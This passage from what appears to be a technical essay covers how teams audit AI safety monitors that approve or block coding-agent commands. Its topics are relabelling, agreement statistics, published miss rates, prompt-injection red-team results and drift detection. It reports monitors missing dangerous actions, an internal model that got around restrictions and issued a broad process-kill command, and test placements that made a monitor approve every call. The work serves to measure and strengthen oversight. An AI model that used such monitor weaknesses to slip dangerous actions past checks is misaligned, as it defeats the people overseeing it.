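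The choice depends on what the labels are for, and for a monitor the defenders have the better case. If "minus" meant "dangerous" in Gwet's example, the raters would not have agreed on any dangerous action, so a value near zero would be a fair warning. The standard that Zhao and colleagues used counts agreement on all items, so a session could score well even if both people got its one rare case wrong.

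The same goes for a case in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), where kappa fell to 0.000 on tasks where one annotator gave every item the common label. The paper treats this as a distortion and relies on AC1 and raw agreement instead. But an annotator who uses only one label gives no evidence that they can tell the two labels apart. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) also gives AC1 more weight than kappa. Across its ten mostly rare codes, AC1 averaged 0.93 and kappa averaged 0.51. But it also reports agreement on the positive cases, so readers can judge the agreement for themselves.

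AC1 can still be useful for finding faulty rules. In the catheter audit, kappa was near zero for several lines of the checklist because hardly any patients qualified, whereas the two lines with the lowest AC1 were the ones the specialists actually disagreed on. However, counting the disputed cases per line would have found the same two lines, which had 37 and 44.

Fixed pass marks for kappa need particular care when danger is rare. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for teams that use AI judges, recommends having experts label 30 to 50 samples and revising the rules until kappa is at least 0.61. A random batch of 50 approvals will usually contain nothing dangerous. If both experts correctly call all 50 safe, kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero.

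### When label errors outnumber real misses

In the earlier relabelling example, a team checked 1,500 of 99,000 approved actions, found 3 dangerous ones and estimated a miss rate of about 50%. The estimate assumed perfect labels. If the relabellers instead wrongly call 0.5% of safe actions dangerous, the 1,497 safe approvals will produce 7 or 8 false "misses", more than twice the number of real ones.

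The team would expect to find about 10.5 dangerous approvals instead of 3, which would scale up to about 690 in the whole log instead of 198. The same error rate has little effect on the count for blocked actions, a fifth of which really are dangerous, so the estimated number of dangerous blocked actions would rise only from 200 to 204. The estimated miss rate would be 77%.

Even careful people can have an error rate of 0.5%. The two people in the 1,000-action example agreed 99% of the time, but each would have about that error rate if all 5 of the actions that only that person called dangerous were safe.

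If relabellers instead overlooked a third of the dangerous actions among both approvals and blocks, both totals would shrink by a third and the estimated miss rate would stay at 50%. In practice they'd probably overlook more among the approvals, since an action subtle enough to fool the monitor may well fool a person too, and the estimated miss rate would then be too low.

If the team knew the false-alarm rate was exactly 0.5%, it could correct for false alarms with the Rogan–Gladen formula. But a true rate of 0.3% or 0.7% would give a very different answer, and measuring a rate of 0.5% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 19,000 actions known to be safe. Reading the suspicious cases again takes far less work.

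### Second readings and adjudication

A second person can reread the 10 or 11 approvals labelled dangerous very quickly. They would catch almost all of the false misses if their mistakes were independent of the first reader's, but the mistakes probably overlap, because a command that looks alarming out of context will alarm most people. If the second reader repeated half of the mistakes, about 4 false misses would remain, still more than the 3 real ones. With so few cases, it is worth asking someone who knows the systems to check what each command actually did.

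A team that rereads only the approvals labelled "dangerous" can lower its count of misses but never raise it. It also needs to reread some approvals labelled "safe", mostly from high-risk groups such as deletions and data transfers, where overlooked misses are most likely.

In adjudication, a third person decides the cases where two relabellers disagree. In the 1,000-action example, the adjudicator's decisions on 10 actions could put the final number of dangerous actions anywhere from 5 to 15. The rule for combining labels can matter as much, so a team should choose it before seeing the results. In the catheter audit, the rate of inappropriate use would have been 0.9% if all three specialists had to agree, 8.5% by majority vote, and 25.6% if a flag from at least one specialist was enough.

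The adjudicator should read both relabellers' reasons without knowing who wrote them, and should be free to leave a case unresolved. The team can then calculate the miss rate twice, counting unresolved cases first as dangerous and then as safe. Chrome for Developers suggests combining three experts' votes into a majority label. That is convenient for testing a model, but the team should keep the original votes, because a 2–1 split may mean the rule is unclear. An adjudicator who sees only disagreements can't catch mistakes that both relabellers made, so the team should also include some cases they agreed on, without saying which they are.

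### How rarity changes reviewers

People get worse at finding things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, found the same problem in experts. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in test mammograms slipped into their ordinary work, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half showed cancer.

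But rarity can also push people the other way. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call dots blue they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them about the effect or paid them to be consistent. In the experiment closest to relabelling, people reviewed written research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

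Feedback may explain the difference. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari, Wolfe and colleagues produced both effects with the same kind of dots. People who were told after each answer whether they were right became more reluctant to report the rare colour, while people who got no feedback became more willing to report it. Relabellers rarely learn whether they were right, so they might start to see danger in ordinary commands, which would add false misses to the monitor's record. If a manager regularly complains about their false alarms, they may become more inclined to answer "safe" instead. Judging dots takes a second and reading an agent's transcript takes minutes, so it's hard to know how large either effect would be in relabelling.

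The team can enrich a batch with extra dangerous actions so that reviewers see them more often. The sample of 1,500 approvals and 300 blocks contains about 63 dangerous actions, or 3.5%. Adding 400 confirmed dangerous actions from older logs would raise the share to 21%. The team leaves the added actions out of the miss rate estimate and applies the usual sampling weights to the rest. It should keep the share of dangerous actions similar across audits, because changing it could shift the reviewers' standards and look like a change in the monitor. Wolfe's group also found that short bursts of common targets with full feedback helped people keep finding targets after they became rare again, so a brief practice set at the start of each session may help.

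### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

Showing reviewers the monitor's verdict would save some reading but could invalidate the audit by biasing their labels toward it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

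The resulting error makes the monitor look better than it is in an audit. If reviewers who saw "approved" agreed with half of the dangerous approvals, the team in the running example would estimate a miss rate of 33% instead of 50%.

Chrome for Developers recommends having a model write the first labels and experts check them, because it says checking is faster. It reports no test of how this affects the labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found that crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, often adopted them, and produced labels that made language models look more accurate. The tasks were subjective, but deciding whether a vague request authorised a deletion is subjective too.

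To blind a reviewer, the team has to hide the monitor's verdict, its reasoning and the name of the stratum, and mix approvals with blocks. It should also cut the transcript off at the proposed action, since the next line often reveals whether the action ran. A record of the command's effects reveals this too, so reviewers should choose a label before they see that record, then revise the label if necessary. The team should keep both labels.

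Having reviewers label some actions twice, within a batch or in different batches, shows whether they agree with themselves. Chrome for Developers suggests that a lone expert relabel a random 10% after a week without seeing the earlier labels. For 1,500 approvals, that would be 150 actions, probably none of them dangerous. It would be better to repeat every action the expert called dangerous, a similar number that were hard to decide, and some easy ones. If the expert changes many labels from dangerous to safe but few the other way, their standard may have moved, but this also happens when many of the first "dangerous" labels were chance errors.

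### AI relabellers

A model can relabel an entire log for less than people would charge for a small sample. It will often give the same label if asked again, but that doesn't make the label accurate. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges in March and April 2026, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. They measured repeatability for 16 of the judges, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored highest, at 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one position over the other by about 69% to 31%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a split of about 62% to 38%.

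Position bias doesn't apply directly when a relabeller judges a single action, because there is no second answer to compare. But a relabeller can still favour one label, and one that called every action safe would also be perfectly repeatable. To look for this bias in a relabelling model, a team could ask it both "Is this action dangerous?" and "Is this action safe?", reverse the order of the permitted answers, and count how many labels change.

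The bias was much weaker in some stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, which came within half a percentage point of an even split. Newer models may well do better. But a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which tests agreement with human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise correct answers. A team should therefore test its relabelling model on real agent actions that experts have already labelled.

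Norman and colleagues also report that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. This gap looks too large. At their assumed chance level of one third, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. They probably excluded ties from the raw figure but not from kappa, so the two measures would cover different cases and not be comparable.

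Asking several models, or one model several times, reduces errors less when their mistakes are correlated. If three relabellers each overlook 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will overlook only 2.8%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured the correlation between errors in repeated votes from the same judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On deliberately tricky comparisons, it was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges.

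Under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues fitted to these votes, the three-vote panel would miss 9.6% of dangerous actions if the votes had a correlation of 0.7, and almost exactly 10% if the correlation were 0.95. Similarly, under the design-effect formula for actions from the same session, five votes with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent votes, and five with a correlation of 0.95 are worth barely more than one.

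In their experiment, going from one vote to three and then five raised the smallest Qwen3 judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 47.5% and 48.2%. This judge is a poor illustration of how correlation reduces the benefit of extra votes, because it was wrong more often than right, and independent votes would have lowered its accuracy. Their predictions across all the single-model panels are better evidence. On the tricky comparisons, predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlation were off by less than 1.

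Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so mixing companies' models doesn't fully solve the problem. Shared errors matter even with a single relabelling model, because the monitor is a language model too. Anthropic's classifier tended to identify a dangerous action but then wrongly treat a vague request as consent. A relabelling model that makes the same mistake will confirm the approval, and the audit won't count the miss. If it repeated half of the monitor's misses, the estimated miss rate would fall from 50% to 33%, just as it would with reviewers who had seen the monitor's verdict.

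A team can measure how often this happens by having people blindly label a sample of the approvals that the relabelling model called safe, with extra weight on vague requests followed by irreversible commands. Until then, agreement between the two models is only weak evidence that the monitor was right.

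## Tests with known answers and bias toward approval

A team depends less on relabellers if it tests the monitor on actions whose correct label it already knows. It can write dangerous actions itself, collect real ones that people have already confirmed as dangerous, or replay past incidents, then count how many the monitor approves.

Tests with known answers can measure a monitor's miss rate, which is hard to estimate from random samples because dangerous actions are rare. If 0.2% of actions are dangerous, a team would have to relabel about 26,000 randomly chosen actions to find 52 dangerous ones. Anthropic instead got its 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee had denied an action or a later check had flagged one.

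A seeded action is a test action with a known answer, placed among the real ones. The team has to make sure it can't run even if the monitor approves it, and mark it in the log so that nobody counts it as real traffic. In a log of 1,000 reviewed actions a day, ten unmarked dangerous test actions would raise the apparent base rate of dangerous actions from 0.2% to 1.2%.

### Published miss rates

| Monitor and test | Dangerous cases | Missed |
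|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, dangerous commands also shown to people | 1,053 | 11% |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks, before and after changes | Not given | 12%, then 7% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70.3% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |
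| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, prompt injection, three kinds of attack | Not given | 0.7% |
| Auto-review, prompt injection, all kinds | Not given | 9.8% |
| Auto-review, MonitoringBench (hard), whole sessions | Not given | 3.9% |

Only the 17% figure comes from actions that agents attempted in ordinary work. If it represents 9 of 52 actions, its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic doesn't give the count, and the fast filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses out of 52, so these figures may be averages over several runs. Anthropic also used this set to tune the fast filter and compare designs, so the classifier may do somewhat worse on actions not used in its development.

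Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review's reviewer denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, in which planted text tries to take over the agent. These cases involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. They say the reviewer mostly allowed those extra cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the labels were wrong, but some of the cases the reviewer denied may have been just as trivial, which would make them false blocks.

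In the reported result on MonitoringBench, a fixed benchmark for monitors, a session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it. This standard is much easier to meet than catching each dangerous action. A monitor that rejected 1% of actions at random would be credited with catching 39% of sessions with 50 reviewed actions.

Attack success rates don't measure a monitor's miss rate either, because the model itself resists some attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models with no monitor at all, so the test provides very little evidence about auto mode's classifier. Without safeguards, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model behaved the same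 way in both modes, about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked got past Auto-review and its sandbox. OpenAI has since released a new version.

The fall from 12% to 7% comes from a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. According to Apollo's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), the work included inserting failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context. Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

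On these held-out attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The 12% and 7% miss rates cover both sets, so they partly reflect attacks that Anthropic had studied. If the held-out miss rate also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic. It also doesn't report whether the strengthened classifier blocks more safe actions, so some of the improvement could come from the classifier being stricter in general.

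### Ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report the highest miss rates in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clean up stored files. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, and there were similar targets nearby that were forbidden. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" did not cover a colleague's job for the same ticket.

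Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond the permitted targets. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). But 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. The test environments kept lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, so when the usual command was missing, the agent often edited the list instead. The classifier checked the other 160 actions and missed 64 of the 91 dangerous ones, or 70.3%.

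Claude Opus labeled the actions by applying the fixed lists. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44, for a reported kappa of 0.82. That value is consistent with comparing four outcomes, such as "dangerous and allowed", but whether auto mode allowed an action was already on record, so only the choice between dangerous and safe was open to disagreement. For that choice alone, kappa would be about 0.76. Ji and colleagues also report that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. But at that rate of disagreement, the full set would have about 30 disputed labels. If 30 of the 115 misses were really safe, the miss rate would be 76%, which is still very high.

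These results are consistent with Anthropic's 17%, as Ji and colleagues point out, because a miss rate is an average over the cases in the test. Anthropic's classifier isn't given the results of the agent's commands, so it may be unable to tell who owns a job, and this test consists largely of such cases. If a tenth of the dangerous actions in a company's traffic resembled the ambiguous ones and the rest resembled Anthropic's 52, the classifier would miss about 22%. If half did, it would miss about 44%. To predict its own miss rate, a team therefore has to estimate how common each kind of danger is in its traffic, which still requires a random sample.

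### Replaying past incidents

The simplest replay gives the current monitor the stored input from an old incident. It takes few resources, and the action is certain to be the same. But it can't show how the agent would respond to a block or whether the agent would find another route.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked for long periods and sometimes got around restrictions, so OpenAI paused its use. The company then added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

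OpenAI gives no counts, and notes that the model doesn't always attempt the same action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. The monitor's catch rate should therefore include only the replays in which the model repeats the action. Suppose a team replays 20 incidents, the agent repeats the dangerous action in 12, and the monitor blocks 10 of those. The catch rate is 10 of 12. Counting the eight replays without the dangerous action as successes would inflate it to 18 of 20.

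The severity labels are also questionable. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command did no harm because it timed out before it ran, but a monitor has to judge a command before anyone knows the outcome, so a team should score the action by what it could have done.

### Weak discrimination or a lenient threshold

A monitor that has started missing more dangerous actions may have become worse at telling them from safe ones, or it may now need more evidence before it blocks. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, distinguishes these explanations. It assumes that every action looks dangerous to some degree. Plotted by how dangerous they look, safe actions form one bell curve and dangerous actions form another, centered higher. The monitor blocks every action above a threshold.

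Let *H* be the share of dangerous actions that the monitor blocks and *F* its false-block rate. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(97.5%) is 1.96. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and *c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d′* is the distance between the curves, and a higher value means the monitor is better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. *c* is the threshold, measured from the midpoint between the curves, and a higher value means the monitor is more lenient. At launch, *z*(83%) is 0.95 and *z*(0.4%) is −2.65, which gives a *d′* of about 3.6 and a *c* of 0.85. The other two monitors in this table are invented, and the last column assumes 200 dangerous actions per 100,000.

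| Monitor | Dangerous actions blocked | False-block rate | *d′* | *c* | Misses and false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 | 0.85 | 34 and 399 |
| More lenient | 70% | 0.1% | 3.6 | 1.28 | 60 and 100 |
| Worse at discriminating | 74% | 0.9% | 3.0 | 0.86 | 52 and 898 |

The lenient monitor distinguishes dangerous actions from safe ones as well as it did at launch, so stricter instructions might be enough to fix it. The monitor in the last row probably needs a better model or more context, because moving its threshold would only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

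A *c* above zero isn't a fault in itself. With a threshold of 0, the launch monitor would have only 7 misses, but about 3,560 false blocks, or nearly 120 extra false blocks for each miss it prevented. When danger is rare, some leniency makes sense, so bias toward approval has to mean movement from the accepted threshold rather than from zero. With *b* as the base rate, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

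*c* = ln[ (1 − *b*)/*b* × (cost of a false block)/(cost of a miss) ] / *d′*.

At a base rate of 0.2%, the launch threshold is best if a miss is about 23 times as bad as a false block, and the lenient threshold is best if a miss is only about 5 times as bad. An owner who thinks losing a database is far worse than 23 unnecessary retries should object to the launch threshold too, but that disagreement with the standard isn't evidence that the monitor has changed.

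Test sets of about 50 dangerous actions are too small to detect such a shift toward approval from misses alone. Given the uncertainty in Anthropic's 17% miss rate, the value of *c* at launch could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1.06. To reliably distinguish a 17% miss rate from a 30% one, a team needs about 170 dangerous test actions in each round. The change in false blocks is much easier to detect, since they would fall from about 40 to about 10 per 10,000 safe actions.

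Auto mode's fast filter has a *d′* of 2.9 and a *c* of −0.07, against 3.6 and 0.85 for the whole pipeline. This suggests that the reasoning stage makes the pipeline better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, as well as more lenient. But the formulas assume that both bell curves are equally wide. If dangerous actions varied about 2.3 times as much as safe ones in how dangerous they looked, a higher threshold could explain the whole difference. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a version of *d′* for curves of unequal width, but it requires the ratio of the widths, which a team can't calculate from a single pair of error rates. A monitor that gives risk scores is easier to analyse, because a team can calculate both error rates at many thresholds.

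On the ambiguous requests, the classifier barely distinguished dangerous actions from safe ones. It blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it saw and 31.9% of the safe ones, giving a *d′* just below zero. Even on job cancellations, where it did best, it blocked 15 of 30 dangerous actions and 6 of 17 safe ones. Auto mode blocked more of both the dangerous and the safe actions when a request concerned production systems rather than development ones, so it became stricter without becoming more accurate.

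A threshold can also move because the text around an action changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against reviews. They varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work and whether each review was labelled with the restaurant's name. The models caught at least 99% of the errors overall, whatever the assistant claimed. But as the claims became more detailed, the most susceptible model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews sharply reduced this effect but didn't remove it. The two strongest models hardly changed. A monitor that reads an agent's explanations, as Auto-review does, could in principle shift in the same way after an update to the agent.

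### When people and the monitor judge the same commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a coding environment set up for the study. They knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it had no effect. Anthropic gives the totals and the disagreements, and the other two cells follow from them:

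| | Person blocked | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode approved | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and auto mode caught 89%. McNemar's test is the usual way to compare two judges on the same cases. It sets aside the 247 commands on which they agreed, and asks whether the other 806 could plausibly have split 800 to 6 if both were equally likely to catch a dangerous command:

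(800 − 6)² / (800 + 6) = 782.

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. The catch rates differ by 75 percentage points, give or take about 3.

This margin treats the 1,053 commands as independent, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of them were different. If there were only nine different commands, for example, a classifier that always missed one of them would miss 11% overall. Such repetition would make the 89% much less certain, though it could hardly reverse the comparison with people.

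The study also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode blocked safe commands, so it can't show whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were too ready to approve. If the testers rejected 3% of safe prompts, the share of all prompts that Claude Code users reject, their *d′* would be about 0.8. Fatigue or habit seems to have contributed, because testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They also had nothing of their own at risk, and might be more careful with their own code.

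The same table shows why a team can't use people's approvals as reference labels. If the team treated the testers' decisions as correct, auto mode would appear to have wrongly blocked 800 of 910 "safe" commands (88%), when all of them were dangerous. Auto mode would also appear to have missed only 6 of 143 dangerous commands (4%), when it actually missed 11%.

Test sets built from people's denials can also understate a monitor's miss rate. Auto mode missed 4% of the commands that testers had blocked, but 12% of those they had approved, presumably because commands that alarm people are also easier for the monitor to catch. Anthropic's 52 real cases came partly from actions that employees had denied, so its 17% miss rate may be too low for dangers that people tend to overlook.

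### Do AI judges lean toward approval?

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most models correctly accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback, which the researchers call agreeableness bias. Overall accuracy can still be high despite this bias, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid.

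The models were lenient, and they were also poor at telling valid feedback from invalid. Accepting 96% of valid feedback and catching 25% of invalid feedback gives a *d′* of only about 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the others but no better at telling the two apart. It caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, and its *d′* was also about 1.1.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies. One rejected feedback whenever at least 4 of the 14 judges objected. It caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote. The other used human labels to estimate each judge's error rates, then corrected the estimated share of valid feedback. With labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, its largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the 4-vote rule. Without any labels, its largest error was 15.8 points.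 Like the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method relies on stable error rates. It also corrects only the total, so if applied to a monitor, it would better estimate how many dangerous actions got through but would not stop any of them.

Newer judges are better but still tend to be lenient. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 27 models could judge whether an agent had completed its task, using 1,019 recordings of agents operating computers. Wrong approvals outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. Part of that gap arises because 57% of the runs were failures, which left more chances for a wrong approval than for a wrong rejection.

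The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, accepted 91.1% of successes and caught 88.9% of failures, for a *d′* of about 2.6 and a *c* near zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran auto mode's classifier in March, accepted 97.5% of successes and caught 80.3% of failures. Its *d′* was slightly higher, at 2.8, so its extra wrong approvals came from a more lenient threshold. On 284 especially hard runs, Opus 4.8 accepted 69.8% of successes and caught 69.7% of failures. Its *c* stayed near zero while its *d′* fell to about 1.0, so its extra errors on these runs came from weaker discrimination.

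Sun and colleagues also found that judges relied more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, and often accepted false claims of success. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's prose from its classifier, although judging a finished task is different from approving a command.

Changing a prompt can shift the balance between wrong approvals and wrong rejections without much changing the total number of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models check 600 answers against the correct ones. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and the level of detail in the prompt barely affected it. But wrong approvals made up 81.3% of errors with a basic prompt and 52.4% with a detailed one. The reference labels came largely from the judges' own consensus, which makes the accuracy figure less reliable. Even so, a team that rewrites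 a monitor's prompt should measure both error rates again, because the monitor's threshold for approval could shift while its accuracy stays the same.

Newer AI judges have mostly lost their bias from the order in which answers appear. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports that swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts by judges from 2026, beyond what repetition alone would change, compared with 37 and 21 in 100 for two judges from 2024. The newer judges reacted no less strongly than the older ones to emotional wording and made-up citations.

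### How test actions can mislead

A monitor may treat a test action differently from a real one. Sharma and colleagues found that auto mode's verdict depended on where they put the instruction that made the agent propose a test call. When they put it in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call, probably because the user seemed to have asked for the action. A team should therefore check that its method of inserting tests doesn't make the user appear to have authorized them.

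Invented company names, tidy folders or unusually blatant commands can make a test recognisable, and a model that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoided this problem by studying 8,600 real transcripts instead of simulated scenarios. Inserting failures into real sessions, as Apollo did, is a compromise between the two approaches. A team can check whether the seeded actions stand out by asking another model to pick them out from real ones. It should also seed safe actions that resemble the dangerous ones, such as deleting a branch that the user named, because otherwise a monitor could get a perfect score by blocking anything unusual.

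Tests on prewritten actions can also miss a model's bias toward approving its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared in the conversation as something they had just done. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. The effect was weak or absent when other models or people had written the actions, as is usually the case in a fixed test set. Auto mode and Auto-review both use a separate model call for the review, which should avoid most of this bias. A team that has an agent check its own actions needs to test the agent on actions it has just proposed.

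A team needs new test actions once developers have used the misses to change the prompt, just as it would need a new relabelled sample. Published tests can also end up in training data, and Lukassen and colleagues warn that theirs might. A team can give developers an open set to work with and keep a hidden set for deciding whether to release a new version. If someone uses a hidden case to explain a failure to the developers, the team should move it to the open set and write a replacement.

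## Detecting change over time

A test set gives a monitor's error rates on the day someone runs it. To learn whether those rates have changed since launch, a team has to keep measuring and decide when a difference is too large to be due to chance.

A team can check for changes by relabelling a few hundred approvals every week, but such samples contain very few dangerous actions. If 0.2% of approvals are dangerous, a random sample of 300 will contain none in 55% of weeks. If the share triples to 0.6%, the sample will still contain none in 16% of weeks. One week's count is therefore weak evidence of whether the share has changed, so the team needs a rule for combining counts from several weeks.

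### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a process goes wrong. The chart plots each period's result and raises an alarm if the result crosses a control limit. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) explains that the limit determines the false-alarm rate and the average run length, which is the average number of periods before an alarm when nothing has changed. A common limit is three standard deviations above the mean. With an average of 0.6 dangerous approvals a week, that is about 0.6 + 3 × √0.6 = 2.9, so the team would investigate any week with three or more.

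CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, carries small excesses over from one week to the next. If *X* is this week's count and *k* is an allowance, the running total is

new total = max(0, old total + *X* − *k*).

The allowance is normally halfway between the usual mean and the mean the team wants to detect (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*). Here that would be 1.2, halfway between 0.6 and 1.8, but an allowance of 1 keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers. If four weeks bring 2, 1, 2 and 2 dangerous approvals, the running total is 1, 1, 2 and then 3. A CUSUM with a limit of 3 raises an alarm in the fourth week, although no week had three dangerous approvals.

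| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more in one week | 44 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| Four or more in one week | 302 weeks | 9.2 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 3 | 84 weeks | 4.1 weeks |
| CUSUM reaches 4 | 235 weeks | 5.4 weeks |

If a team wants false alarms to be years apart, CUSUM finds the change about four weeks sooner. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) reports a similar advantage on records of escalator faults and repairs. Its CUSUM passed a very cautious limit by the 16th observation. An ordinary control chart with a much looser limit never gave an alarm, because no single observation was extreme enough.

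These averages assume that the team knows the launch rate. In the earlier relabelling example, 3 dangerous approvals in a sample of 1,500 were compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 0.58%. If the true launch rate was 0.4%, the first rule in the table would give a false alarm about every eight weeks. Neither chart can identify the cause of a real rise, which may be that agents are proposing more dangerous actions.

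Franck and colleagues built a CUSUM that compares each predicted probability with the outcome. In simulations, it raised an alarm after about 37 predictions on average when the true odds had doubled, and after about 234 when nothing had changed. The simulated probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so events were common. If a monitor gives most actions a risk of about 0.2%, each label carries roughly a fiftieth as much information about a doubling of the odds, so detecting one would take thousands of labels instead of dozens.

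### Why repeated significance tests give false alarms

A team might run an ordinary significance test every week instead of using a control chart, and investigate whenever the *p*-value falls below 0.05. If nothing has changed, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 52 independent weekly tests have a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of producing at least one. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that daily checks will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year.

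Scientists make this mistake too. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking if their results were significant. A dashboard that retests after every new label has the same fault, except that it never stops collecting data.

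Specialised drift detectors can have the same problem. Farran ran seven from a popular software library on streams of 2,500 observations in which nothing had changed. Four gave false alarms on at least 90% of the streams, including the Page–Hinkley test, which did so on 99.6%. Franck and colleagues point out that Page–Hinkley is another name for CUSUM, so the method itself probably didn't cause the false alarms. Farran used the library's default settings, but a CUSUM needs a limit chosen for the data it will monitor.

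### A running bet that nothing has changed

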